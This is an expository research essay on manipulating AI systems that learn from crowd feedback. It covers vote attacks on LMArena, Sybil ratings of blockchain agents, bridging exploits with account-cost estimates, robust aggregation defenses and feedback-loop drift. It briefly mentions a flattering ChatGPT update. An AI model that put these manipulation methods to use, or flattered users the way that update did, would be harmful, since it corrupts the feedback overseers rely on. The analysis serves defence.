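Public leaderboards for language models are a case where the share clearly matters. Visitors to a site such as LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) vote between answers from two anonymous models. The site usually converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that model *A* beats model *B* with probability

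*P*(*A* beats *B*) = *e*<sup>*ξ*<sub>*A*</sub></sup> / (*e*<sup>*ξ*<sub>*A*</sub></sup> + *e*<sup>*ξ*<sub>*B*</sub></sup>),

where *ξ* is a model's score. The scores depend on one another, so a vote between two rivals can change the rank of a third model that neither voter nor site was comparing.

Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated attacks on a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes covering 55 models. Moving a model up two or three places often took less than 2% of the votes, or about 2,000. With up to 10,000 strategic votes, 23 of the models rose more than ten places, and the largest gain was 20. The researchers did not try this on a live site, where an attacker would also have to guess which anonymous models had written the answers. They identified most of the open models they tested with more than 80% precision, but the proprietary ones with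 only about 40–50%, compared with 25% by chance.

The number of votes needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. This fits the explanation above, because every honest vote on a leaderboard affects the same small set of scores and so counteracts the manipulation. LMArena's main text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so manipulating it might take about 100,000 votes, or 2%. That estimate is uncertain, since the largest dataset tested was only twice the size of the original. Smaller leaderboards, such as those for code and search, have about as many votes as the original dataset and would be much easier to manipulate.

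In one of the attacks, a model's supporters vote sincerely for the better answer but keep asking the kind of question that their model handles unusually well. In the simulations, this raised models by up to 15 places, and as few as 500 such prompts could change a ranking. The attack raised one model 45 places when combined with adding copies of other models to the leaderboard.

Similarly, members of the gardening forum who enjoy the assistant's jokes could keep starting lighthearted threads where jokes are welcome, and honestly approve of the replies. The assistant might then learn to joke more everywhere, including with the member whose tomatoes have just died. Checking votes for sincerity would not reveal the problem, because every vote would be sincere.

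## Whether better ways of combining judgments can stop coordinated groups

A hundred people can reverse the gardening forum's verdict on tomato jokes because the forum counts every reaction equally. Many researchers blame the counting and think scattered reactions are usable if the developer chooses a better aggregation rule, such as one that ignores extreme ratings, makes people earn their influence, or looks for agreement between people who usually disagree.

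In the forum example, 140 honest members out of 10,000 disapproved of the jokes and 60 approved, and then 100 conspirators also approved. Under a simple count, 81 conspirators would have been enough to bring the jokes back.

### Medians and trimmed means

Suppose members rate the jokes from 0 to 100 instead of pressing a button. The 140 objectors give them 20 and the 60 supporters give them 80, for a mean of 38, and the assistant will resume joking if the score passes 50. To raise the mean of *n* ratings from *m* to *τ*, when the highest possible rating is *v*<sub>max</sub>, conspirators need

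*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (*v*<sub>max</sub> − *τ*)

top ratings. Here that is 200 × 12/50 = 48, and a 49th takes the score past 50. A mean is therefore easier to overturn than a simple count, because conspirators can exaggerate.

The formula comes from *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on public blockchains. ERC-8004's registry puts almost no limit on the size of a rating. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, so a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought the mean to zero.

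A median, the middle value when the ratings are in order, doesn't have this weakness, because a rating of −155,000 counts as just one more low rating. An attacker must control about half of all ratings to move the median wherever they like. Statisticians call this share the breakdown point, and for the mean it is zero. A trimmed mean is a compromise that drops a fixed share of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest.

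Yet the median gives the forum no more protection than a simple count. With 81 conspirators there are 281 ratings, of which 140 are 20s, so the median is 80. A minority of attackers can't push the median beyond the range of honest ratings, but they can move it within that range, which in a divided forum includes both approval and disapproval. Trimming doesn't help either, because removing all 100 conspirators means dropping the top third of the ratings and also the bottom third, all of them from objectors. The remaining 40 objectors and 60 supporters have a mean rating of 56, which is high enough for the jokes to return.

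These methods work much better when honest people agree. If 180 of the 200 honest members had given the jokes a 20, the median would have stayed at 20 despite the conspirators, while the mean would have risen to about 51.

Agreement among honest participants does not help once fake accounts are the majority. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) simulated hospitals training a shared model to predict patient deaths. Each hospital trained the model on its own records and shared only the resulting changes. Three robust ways of combining these changes worked while fake hospitals were a minority, but all three failed when half of the participants were fakes that had trained on real records with the outcomes reversed. A method for detecting suspiciously similar participants caught identical fakes but missed those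 that varied their contributions slightly.

Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, studied attacks on search engines that learn from clicks. They considered only attackers who control less than half of the participants, because a larger share would make manipulation trivial. They found that the defenses can cause problems even when nobody is attacking. A rule that discards outliers will sometimes discard input from honest people with unusual needs.

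### Making people earn their influence

Another approach is to give more weight to people whose earlier reactions proved informative. In *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, Resnick and Sami summarize one such method, the influence limiter, which they introduced in 2007. They designed it for recommender systems, which use other people's ratings to predict what a target user will like.

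When someone rates an item, the system records how much that rating changed its prediction for the target. If the target later rates the same item, the system can calculate whether the change made the prediction better or worse. Each rater has a balance that starts at *c*/*n*, where *n* is the number of fake accounts the designer wants to withstand and *c* is the total damage the designer will tolerate. In simplified notation, let *R*<sub>*t*</sub> be the balance before a person's rating number *t*, and let Δ<sub>*t*</sub> be the amount by which that rating reduces the prediction error. The new balance is

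*R*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *R*<sub>*t*</sub> + Δ<sub>*t*</sub>.

The system scales down the rating's effect so that, even in the worst case, Δ<sub>*t*</sub> is no lower than −*R*<sub>*t*</sub>, which keeps the balance from falling below zero. Each account can therefore do at most *c*/*n* more harm than good, so the net damage from *n* accounts is at most *c*.

Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 30% chance that the gardener will approve of a joke about her tomatoes. If she disapproves, the squared error is 0.3², or 0.09. With *c* = 0.1 and *n* = 100, each new account can add at most 0.001 to that error. All hundred conspirators could raise it to 0.19, which corresponds to a prediction of about 44%, so an assistant that jokes only above 50% would not make the joke. It would take 161 new accounts to push the prediction past 50%. If the gardener then disapproved of the joke, the accounts would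 have used up their balances and would have to make helpful ratings before they could mislead the assistant again.

Honest newcomers start with the same tiny balance, so the system also discards much of the information in their ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater is at most of the order of log(*n*/*c*), and that any system with the same protection must lose about that much in the worst case, because it can't distinguish an informed rater from someone guessing at random until it has many ratings. The loss grows slowly with the number of fake accounts. Preparing for 10,000 instead of 100 raises the natural logarithm of *n*/*c* in this example from 6.9 to 11.5. But the loss grows without limit, so no useful recommender can withstand an attacker with unlimited accounts.

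Even a modest probation could be a serious problem in a forum. The chat agent Cobot got only about 12 reactions per person, and honest members who react that rarely would still have almost no influence. The limiter also requires a target whose later reactions the attacker doesn't control. This requirement is easy to meet when the target is one gardener, but the natural target for a norm is the whole forum, including the conspirators. And the limiter counts only a rating's immediate effect, though Resnick and Sami acknowledge that an attacker may be able to rate in ways that distort later predictions.

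*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* describes a later protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. The guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even when the groups have incompatible tastes, so it would suit a forum where some members enjoy dark humor and others hate it. But because the limit applies to each user, someone with more accounts can still do more damage.

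### Separating helpers from trolls

Developers can also try to identify dishonest users and delete their reactions before training. Ju, Xu and colleagues at Meta tested this in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022). In their benchmark, users label messages as safe or unsafe, and a classifier learns from the labels. Half the users are helpers, who label correctly, and the other half are trolls of various kinds. Ordinary trolls reverse 80% of their labels. "Gaslight" trolls submit only unsafe messages that are hard to recognize, and mark them all as safe.

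To find suspicious labels, the researchers divided the data into parts and predicted the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. One filter deleted every label that disagreed with the prediction. A second filter first deleted everything from users whose labels disagreed too often, then deleted any remaining labels that disagreed. The table gives the classifier's final error rates.

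| Training data | Helpers only | Ordinary trolls | Trolls who call everything safe | Gaslight trolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 4% | 31% | 21% | 21% |
| Filtered label by label | 5% | 19% | 20% | 31% |
| Filtered by user, then by label | 5% | 12% | 10% | 28% |
| All troll data removed | 4% | 8% | 6% | 5% |

A user's record helps identify trolls because they tend to mislabel repeatedly. A single odd label could be a mistake, but a user with eight odd labels out of ten is probably mislabeling on purpose. However, both filters did worse than no filter against gaslight trolls. Ju and colleagues suggest this was partly because the model had no correctly labeled examples of such messages to counter the trolls' labels.

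The researchers also tested the idea on conversations from BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in the United States. Paid workers judged 31% of the human messages to be of poor quality, and 42% of those to be rude or inappropriate. On 527 labeled messages, scoring each message together with the user's other messages identified trolls better than scoring it alone. This supports the main finding in a live setting, but only indirectly, because the researchers were detecting bad messages, not dishonest feedback. They also didn't test whether errors would build up over repeated rounds of training.

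On the gardening forum, the outcome would depend on which honest votes the filter deleted by mistake. One of Ju and colleagues' methods caught 95% of the ordinary trolls' false labels, but 48% of the labels it deleted were honest. At those rates, a filter would remove 95 of the hundred conspirators' votes and about 88 honest ones. If it deleted the same share of honest votes from each side, about 78 votes against the jokes and 39 in favor would remain, and the jokes would stay banned. But the conspirators have made approval the majority view, so a filter that learns from the votes may mistake objectors for trolls. If all 88 deleted honest votes were objections, only 52 objections would remain against 65 approvals, and the conspirators would win.

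Conspirators could also vote honestly on everything except the jokes, so their voting records would look reliable. Developers can catch careless or dishonest hired raters by using test questions with known answers, but *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that this is infeasible with ordinary anonymous users.

Filtering out unreliable raters can change a verdict even when there are no trolls. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing highly inconsistent raters from preference data reversed, for 18.6% of prompts, the majority's judgment of whether content was harmful. Deciding whose reactions are reliable enough to count therefore partly decides what the norm will be, because the inconsistency didn't cancel out as random noise would.

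### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Bridging, which gives extra weight to agreement between people who usually disagree, is meant to avoid judging individuals. The best-known example is Community Notes on the social network X, where users write short notes that add context to misleading posts and other users rate the notes. X shows a note publicly only if people with different viewpoints rate it helpful. Meta has deployed a similar algorithm.

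Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, describe the core of the system. It predicts the rating that user *u* gives note *n*, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

*r̂*<sub>*un*</sub> = *μ* + *i*<sub>*u*</sub> + *i*<sub>*n*</sub> + *f*<sub>*u*</sub>*f*<sub>*n*</sub>.

Here *μ* is an overall average, *i*<sub>*u*</sub> is how generous the user tends to be, and *i*<sub>*n*</sub> is how helpful the note seems to people in general. The factors *f*<sub>*u*</sub> and *f*<sub>*n*</sub> place the user and the note on a single scale of viewpoints, which usually corresponds to politics. The system finds the values that best fit all the ratings, with a penalty on large values. If only one side likes a note, the product *f*<sub>*u*</sub>*f*<sub>*n*</sub> accounts for most of that side's high ratings and *i*<sub>*n*</sub> stays low. X typically requires *i*<sub>*n*</sub> to exceed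 0.40.

Suppose the gardening forum uses this rule to decide whether the assistant may joke about dead plants. Members' other reactions put earnest gardeners at −0.5 on the scale and playful ones at +0.5. All 140 objectors are earnest and rate the jokes 0, and all 60 supporters are playful and rate them 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let *μ* be 0.17 and every *i*<sub>*u*</sub> be 0, and ignore the penalty. The formula fits both camps exactly when

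0.17 + *i*<sub>*n*</sub> − 0.5*f*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0 and 0.17 + *i*<sub>*n*</sub> + 0.5*f*<sub>*n*</sub> = 1,

which gives *f*<sub>*n*</sub> = 1 and *i*<sub>*n*</sub> = 0.33. The jokes fall short of 0.40. If a hundred playful conspirators also rate them 1, the average rating in the playful camp is still 1, so the score doesn't change. No number of votes from that camp could bring the jokes back.

But a proposal to *ban* the jokes would also score 0.33, because only the earnest camp supports it. Bridging then endorses neither option, and the outcome depends on the developer's default. Bridging often leaves questions unsettled on Community Notes, where, as of January 2025, 88% of 1.85 million notes still lacked enough agreement to count as either helpful or unhelpful.

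Conspirators can also pretend to disagree with each other. The system infers people's viewpoints from their past ratings, so a group can build up different rating histories and then agree on the note it wants to promote. In the forum, 23 conspirators whose histories put them in the earnest camp would raise that camp's average to 0.14 and the jokes' score to just over 0.40. A simple count would require 81 conspirators. Bridging protects the forum from many open supporters, but it gives great weight to approval from people who appear to belong to the opposing camp.

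Selvam and colleagues tested this possibility in simulations with real Community Notes data, estimating how many added ratings would push a recent note over the threshold. Fewer than ten ratings were enough for up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores if attackers could appear anywhere on the scale, and for 7.0% if attackers were limited to the narrower range that the simulated accounts reached. No note that had scored low enough to count as unhelpful could be pushed over the threshold with so few ratings. They also found that an "unhelpful" rating can *raise* a note's score. If a note's supporters all come from one side and someone even further to that side rejects it, the formula treats the note as more appealing to the other side.

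They estimate that promoting one note costs $30.50, which covers ten prepaid phone plans at $3 each, to run ten accounts for a month, and ten ratings at five cents each. The estimate covers only the core formula, without X's other safeguards. X also checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes together, recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and requires at least four helpful ratings from each side. The first two safeguards matter more as attackers reuse accounts, while the third adds little because the attackers already appear on both sides. A promoted note also attracts more raters, who may vote it back down.

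Several of the researchers work on Community Notes at xAI, and X adopted a further defense that they developed. It recalculates each note's score using only ratings that X requested, and doesn't show the note if this score differs too much from the original. An attacker can't choose which accounts X will ask, so the researchers estimate that if X asked 1% of users, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts.

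For the gardening forum, the benefit depends on how many of the invited members answer. If the forum only counted the reactions of a random tenth of its members, it would have about 14 objections, 6 honest approvals and 10 approvals from conspirators, and the jokes would still return. But if it asked 1,000 random members and 20% of the honest ones replied, it would expect 139 objections, 59 honest approvals and 10 approvals from conspirators, so the ban would survive. About 740 of the forum's 10,000 accounts would have to be conspirators to overturn it.

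Many of the other possible defenses cause delays. X could raise the threshold or require more ratings, but good notes would then take longer to appear, and a correction does less good after a false post has spread. Puzzles that block automated voting would slow honest raters too. The gardening forum can use slower defenses, since waiting another week to decide about jokes does little harm.

### Removing the reasons to lie

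Economists would ask why people misreport their preferences and whether a rule could make honesty the best strategy. Such a rule is called strategyproof, meaning that nobody can get an outcome they like better by lying, whatever everyone else reports.

An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that common methods of preference training amount to a voting rule called the Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher people rank it. This rule isn't strategyproof, meaning people can sometimes get a result they prefer by misreporting their rankings. Suppose 110 gardeners rank a serious assistant first, a gently funny one second and a darkly funny one last, and 90 gardeners have the opposite ranking. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, serious gets 220 points, gentle 200 and dark 180. If 21 of the 90 falsely rank gentle first, it gets 221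 points and wins, which they prefer to a win for serious.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that lying can do much more damage when a system learns how strongly people care about each feature of an answer. In the worst case, a single strategic rater can make the trained model almost useless to everyone else by pretending to care strongly about a feature that nobody, including the rater, cares about.

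However, with *k* raters, any fully strategyproof method can provide as little as 1/*k* of the best achievable average benefit. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that any strategyproof rule either always follows one person or always chooses between the same two options. That person may disagree with everybody else, or both options may be nearly worthless.

Kleine Buening and colleagues therefore settle for limiting how much any rater can gain by lying. Their method estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and picks the behavior that does best under the least favorable estimate consistent with the data. If the model can adjust every feature independently, as the method assumes, a rater's possible gain from lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*), where *d* is the number of features and *n* is the number of comparisons each rater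 makes. The bound on the loss in average benefit includes a term that grows with *k*√(*d*/*n*), where *k* is the number of raters. Ignoring constants, with 200 raters and ten features, each rater would have to make 400,000 comparisons to bring that term down to 1. This is a worst-case bound, and the method may need far less data in practice, but it is better suited to a few raters who each make many comparisons than to thousands of people who react once a month.

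Limiting what raters can express may also reduce their incentive to lie. According to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), ordinary preference training approaches a strategyproof rule if raters can misreport which answer they prefer but not how strongly they prefer it.

None of this would have protected the gardening forum. With only two options, a majority vote is already strategyproof, because a member who wants the jokes back can't do better than vote for them. Some of the conspirators enjoy the jokes, so their votes were truthful. Others enjoy mischief, and the vote gave them the result they wanted. Strategyproofness also only guarantees that one person can't gain by misreporting alone. A group may still gain by coordinating, and the guarantee assumes each rater is a different person.

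### What an account costs

All these methods depend on how much it costs to create another account. The table shows how many fake accounts it would take to bring back the tomato jokes under the assumptions above. The first price is Selvam and colleagues' estimate for a month's phone plan, and the second is the median cost of a rating on Base, the cheapest of the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied.

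| How the forum combines reactions | Fake accounts needed | At $3 each | At $0.0027 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of ratings from 0 to 100 | 49 | $147 | $0.13 |
| Simple count or median | 81 | $243 | $0.22 |
| Influence limiter (new accounts) | 161 | $483 | $0.43 |
| Bridging (accounts that look earnest) | 23 | $69 | $0.06 |
| Replies from a random sample | about 740 | $2,220 | $2.00 |

A coordinated group needs about 32 times as many accounts under the best rule in the table as under the worst, while the price of an account varies by a factor of more than 1,000. The figures exclude labor, which matters most for bridging because each account needs a believable history.

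ERC-8004's registry stops an agent's owner from rating the agent, but accounts cost almost nothing, so the owner can rate it from a new one. Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first funds from a common source. By this test, 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base appeared to be Sybil accounts. A shared source of funds doesn't prove that one party controls the accounts, but the largest groups also moved from agent to agent giving similar scores with the same labels.

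The suspected fake accounts had written 41% of the scored feedback on Ethereum, 96% on BNB Smart Chain and 93% on Base. On BNB Smart Chain and Base, even a median would mostly reflect these accounts' feedback. When the researchers deleted the suspicious feedback, 78% of rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had none left, so even a perfect filter would have left most of these agents without a reputation.

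Xiong and colleagues do recommend a median or trimmed mean, along with limits on the size of ratings and on how much one reviewer can contribute. One reviewer on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. But they also recommend giving more weight to reviewers who can show they used the agent. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came with no evidence of a payment or a task. Requiring such evidence would make a fake review cost at least as much as a real purchase. A chatbot company has the conversation as evidence, though an attacker needs only time to produce a free conversation.

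Checking identities directly makes it harder to attack a system with fake participants. In Tertulino and colleagues' simulations, a system that accepted contributions only from hospitals with official credentials performed as well as if there had been no attack, even when 60% of the would-be participants were fake. The check didn't stop attacks by genuine hospitals that reversed their own data, but combining it with a median protected the system against both attacks. This is good evidence that identity checks and robust statistics solve different problems. The check keeps attackers in the minority, and the median can then limit their influence on the result.

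Unlike hospitals, however, gardeners don't have licenses. A forum could require a phone number or a long-standing account, but Selvam and colleagues warn that stricter checks exclude legitimate contributors. People who discuss an illness or criticize their government may have good reasons to stay anonymous. And if the hundred conspirators are all real gardeners, they will pass any identity check.

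### Defenses at release

Because no aggregation rule is safe, a developer also needs defenses between learning a norm and acting on it everywhere. One is delay, which Leibo and colleagues suggested for newly learned norms. Community Notes, for example, has a stabilization period, during which it collects more ratings for notes that have provisionally passed. If another 200 honest gardeners react during such a period and split the same way, the margin against the jokes doubles to 160, and the hundred conspirators are too few to overcome it. But waiting helps only if new evidence arrives. Members can't react to jokes that the assistant has stopped making, so the forum would have to show them examples or ask them directly.

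In a staged rollout, the developer gives a new version to a small group first. If 500 random members see the jokes, the other 9,500 are spared while the developer checks the result. But the trial shouldn't depend on counting reactions, because those 500 would include about five conspirators. About ten of the others would react, seven against the jokes and three in favor, so the conspirators' votes would make the jokes win eight to seven. Sincere reactions can also be misleading, as they were with OpenAI's flattering ChatGPT update. Someone has to read the conversations and compare them with a standard that doesn't come from the same votes.

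Fixed tests provide such a standard because voters can't change the right answers. Before each release, the developer can check how the assistant answers a set of prepared messages, including one from an upset gardener. But the tests cover only what their writers thought of, and they can miss narrow changes, as the general knowledge test did in the *LLM Hypnosis* experiments. And even if the forum really did come to enjoy dark humor, the new behavior would fail until somebody revised the tests.

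Genuine past reactions can also be used to test incoming updates. *Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (Gregoriadis, de Vos and colleagues, 2026) studied search tools that learn from clicks and exchange updates without a central server. In a network of 100 users where 20 sent corrupted updates, one attack cut the honest users' ranking accuracy from 0.42 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. With RankGuard, the defense the paper proposes, each user's device checks how well an incoming update explains that user's own past clicks. The more the update improves on the current model, the more of it the device adopts. RankGuard outperformed the other defenses in most of the paper's tests.

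Nobody else can add clicks to a user's private history, so fake accounts can't corrupt the test itself. However, Gregoriadis and colleagues assume that each device receives messages from a fair random sample of the others, and they rely on other defenses to stop Sybil attacks on that sampling. The approach suits search because people can have different rankings. It would help the gardening assistant learn which members enjoy jokes, but the forum would still need another way to decide how the assistant should behave in threads that everyone reads.

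If a bad norm gets through anyway, the developer can roll the system back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. The developer also has to find and delete the votes that corrupted the new version, or the next round of training may produce the same behavior. A rollback discards whatever the system has learned from honest users since the earlier version. That loss is small if someone notices the problem within a day, but if a coordinated group has been shifting the assistant's behavior a little each week, the developer may not know which version to restore.

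## How norms drift when a system shapes the people who judge it

An assistant's learned behavior can also drift, which means it changes gradually without an attacker or anyone else choosing the change. Learning errors cause some drift, as in the shopping models that got worse under nightly updates, and changes in who uses a system cause more. Drift is hardest to notice when the system has influenced its users, because the people who might have objected have changed along with it.

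Recommender systems, such as those that rank social media feeds, have the longest record of learning from mass reactions. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* (2025), Twitter's 42 million daily users wrote about 400 million posts a day, but each user read only a few hundred. The software picks candidates from these posts and ranks them, usually by how likely the user is to click, reply, share or keep watching, because platforms earn money from attention.

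This creates a feedback loop in which a system's outputs change the reactions it later learns from. People can react only to what they see, which may also change what they like, what others choose to write, and who stays.

A norm can come to look more popular just because people who dislike it leave. Suppose 52% of the gardening forum's 10,000 members like the assistant's jokes about dead plants, and 5% of those who dislike them leave each month. After a year, 5,200 members who like the jokes remain, along with about 2,600 who don't. Approval has risen to 67% although nobody has changed their mind. Bridging would offer less and less protection, because the camp whose agreement it requires would be shrinking.

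### How a small lead grows

Now suppose nobody leaves, but members get used to whatever they see. Let *p* be the share who approve of the jokes. In each round, the assistant jokes with everyone if *p* is above one half and with nobody if it is below. Approval then moves a tenth of the way toward what the assistant showed:

*p*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = *p*<sub>*t*</sub> + 0.1(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − *p*<sub>*t*</sub>),

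where *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the assistant joked and 0 if it didn't. From 0.52, approval rises to 0.568 after one round and about 0.83 after ten. From 0.48, it falls to 0.432 and then to about 0.17. Two forums that started 4 percentage points apart are now about 67 points apart.

In both forums, the share of members who are content with the assistant's behavior has risen from 52% to 83%. A developer who tracked satisfaction would count both as successes, even though chance could have decided which way each forum went. If 200 randomly chosen members react in a forum where 52% like the jokes, there is about a one in four chance that a majority will be against the jokes.

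Much of this drift comes from letting the majority decide everything. If the assistant instead joked in a share *p* of conversations, *s* would equal *p* and approval would stay where it was. The one-tenth is also invented. Real influence could be much weaker, and people sometimes tire of a joke they hear too often.

### Stable outcomes and good outcomes

Researchers call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that thinks a borrower may default, charges a high interest rate, and so makes default more likely. Write *θ* for a model's settings, *D*(*θ*) for the data people produce once that model is in use, and *ℓ* for its error on one example. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data chooses

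*θ*<sub>*t*+1</sub> = argmin<sub>*θ*</sub> E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>)</sub> *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*),

meaning the settings with the lowest average error on the reactions to the previous version. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower average error on the data that *it* produced, so that it minimizes

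PR(*θ*) = E<sub>*Z*∼*D*(*θ*)</sub> *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*).

A biased-coin example from Perdomo and colleagues also fits the forum. Suppose a playful member would approve of a joke 70% of the time if the system predicted an even chance. Her chance of approving rises or falls with the prediction, by a fifth of the prediction's distance from 50%, perhaps because the system presents jokes more confidently when it expects her to like them. If it predicts 70%, she approves 74% of the time. Retraining raises the prediction to 74%, which raises her approval to 74.8%, and further retraining brings both toward the stable point of 75%.

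The optimal prediction, which gives the smallest average squared error, is about 83%, although she would then approve only 77% of the time. Its error is 0.183, compared with 0.188 at the stable point, where retraining no longer changes the prediction. The error is smaller because the exaggerated prediction makes her behavior more predictable. Neither figure measures whether she is better off with more jokes.

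Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the error function is smooth and suitably bowl-shaped and the data respond only mildly to changes in the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Perdomo and colleagues also give conditions under which stable and optimal models are close. But Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, point out that a stable model can be far from optimal, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that in general neither property implies the other.

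The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data. But reactions on a forum depend on its history. Members who have had a year to get used to an assistant's jokes will react differently from members who are new to them. In the small model above, always joking and never joking can both last indefinitely, and the forum's history determines which one occurs.

### Votes that attract votes

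The small model assumes that exposure changes approval. This can happen when people see how others have voted. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, ran a five-month experiment on 101,281 comments at a news discussion site, giving randomly chosen comments an early upvote or downvote. Random assignment matters because good comments attract upvotes anyway.

An early upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final ratings by an average of 25%. Early downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but other users corrected them with upvotes, and the two effects canceled out. *Views you can use?* (Dizikes, 2013) reports that early upvotes raised ratings in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT, general news or "fun".

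At least part of the upvotes' effect came from people changing their opinions, since the share of upvotes rose within groups of similar users. More people also voted, but Taylor (2013), in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, says the team found little evidence that the upvotes attracted a different set of voters.

If the gardening forum displays its thumbs counts, then, a few early enthusiasts could have more influence than the same number of latecomers. Undeserved praise may also last longer than undeserved blame. Hiding the count until a member has voted would remove the most obvious cause of both effects. YouTube stopped showing dislike counts in 2021, though according to The Independent it did so to discourage coordinated attacks. The finding matters less for a private chatbot, whose users don't see one another's ratings.

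### What likes teach people

Users also learn from reactions. *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues, 2021) studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 people. Half had tweeted about a bitter Supreme Court confirmation and half about an airline that had a passenger dragged off a plane. Software trained on 26,000 hand-labeled tweets identified moral outrage. When the likes and shares for a user's outrage doubled, the user expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day. This estimate adjusts for how much the user tweeted and for the other feedback they received.

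The increase of 2.5% a day probably doesn't compound, because the effect was smaller for users who had been tweeting longer. If it did compound, outrage would double in four weeks. The effect was also smaller in politically extreme networks, where users expressed more outrage to begin with and could see from their feeds that it was normal.

Tweets alone can't show that the likes caused the outrage, so the researchers ran two experiments with 120 people each. Participants browsed a feed from an unfamiliar network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes, and participants who had seen only neutral tweets started out neutral but gradually switched to outrage. In the second, participants whose network rewarded neutral tweets learned to post those. People can learn from likes to post either kind of tweet, depending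 on which one their audience rewards. But the researchers had told participants to seek likes, and they measured what participants posted rather than what they felt.

*A computational reward learning account of social media engagement* (2021) supports the general mechanism. It found that reward learning models fit people's posting in four large datasets and that, in an experiment, changing the rate of likes changed how quickly people posted. Organizations adapt too. According to internal documents reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2021, some European political parties told Facebook that its algorithm had made them shift their policy positions toward ones that did better on the platform.

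This complicates the proposal that an assistant should learn norms by watching members praise and scold each other. If members have learned to scold because scolding earns likes, the assistant will pick up a norm that the forum's software helped create.

### When anger counts as approval

In 2017, Facebook began giving emoji reactions, including the angry face, five times the weight of a like when it ranked posts. A post with 10 likes and 15 angry faces would score 85, more than a post with 80 likes. People often press the angry face to show disapproval, but the formula counted it as a reason to show the post to more people.

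One Facebook employee asked whether giving the angry emoji five times the weight of a like would favor controversial posts over agreeable ones. Nieman Lab (2021), summarizing a *Washington Post* investigation, reports that the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook had reduced the emoji's weight to four likes in 2018 and later reduced it to zero (The Week, *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*). Users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and they were as active as before.

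*Reason* magazine (2021) objects that the "love" reaction had the same extra weight as the "angry" reaction and that people used it about 25 times as often (11 billion clicks a week against 429 million). That is a fair correction to the idea that Facebook's formula mainly rewarded anger. But sitewide totals don't show which reactions decided the ranking of political posts, and the results of setting the angry reaction's weight to zero are better evidence that the weight had mattered.

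### Engagement, stated preferences and attitudes

Heavy engagement might still mean that people want what they get. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each user. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed, then asked the user about all of them in random order.

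Compared with tweets in the chronological feed, tweets chosen by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about their opponents (by 0.17). Readers liked the algorithm's selection very slightly better overall (by 0.06) but liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). Twitter's internal tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so time spent was a poor guide to whether users valued the political tweets it chose. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined the feeds of 715 American users and also attributes the gap between a feed and its users' stated values to tensions within engagement.

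Asking people what they want has its own bias. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted, anger and partisanship fell. Most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. A system that ranked tweets this way might produce a calmer and more one-sided feed. But the researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, so they could not test whether users would have welcomed tweets from the other side that were more civil.

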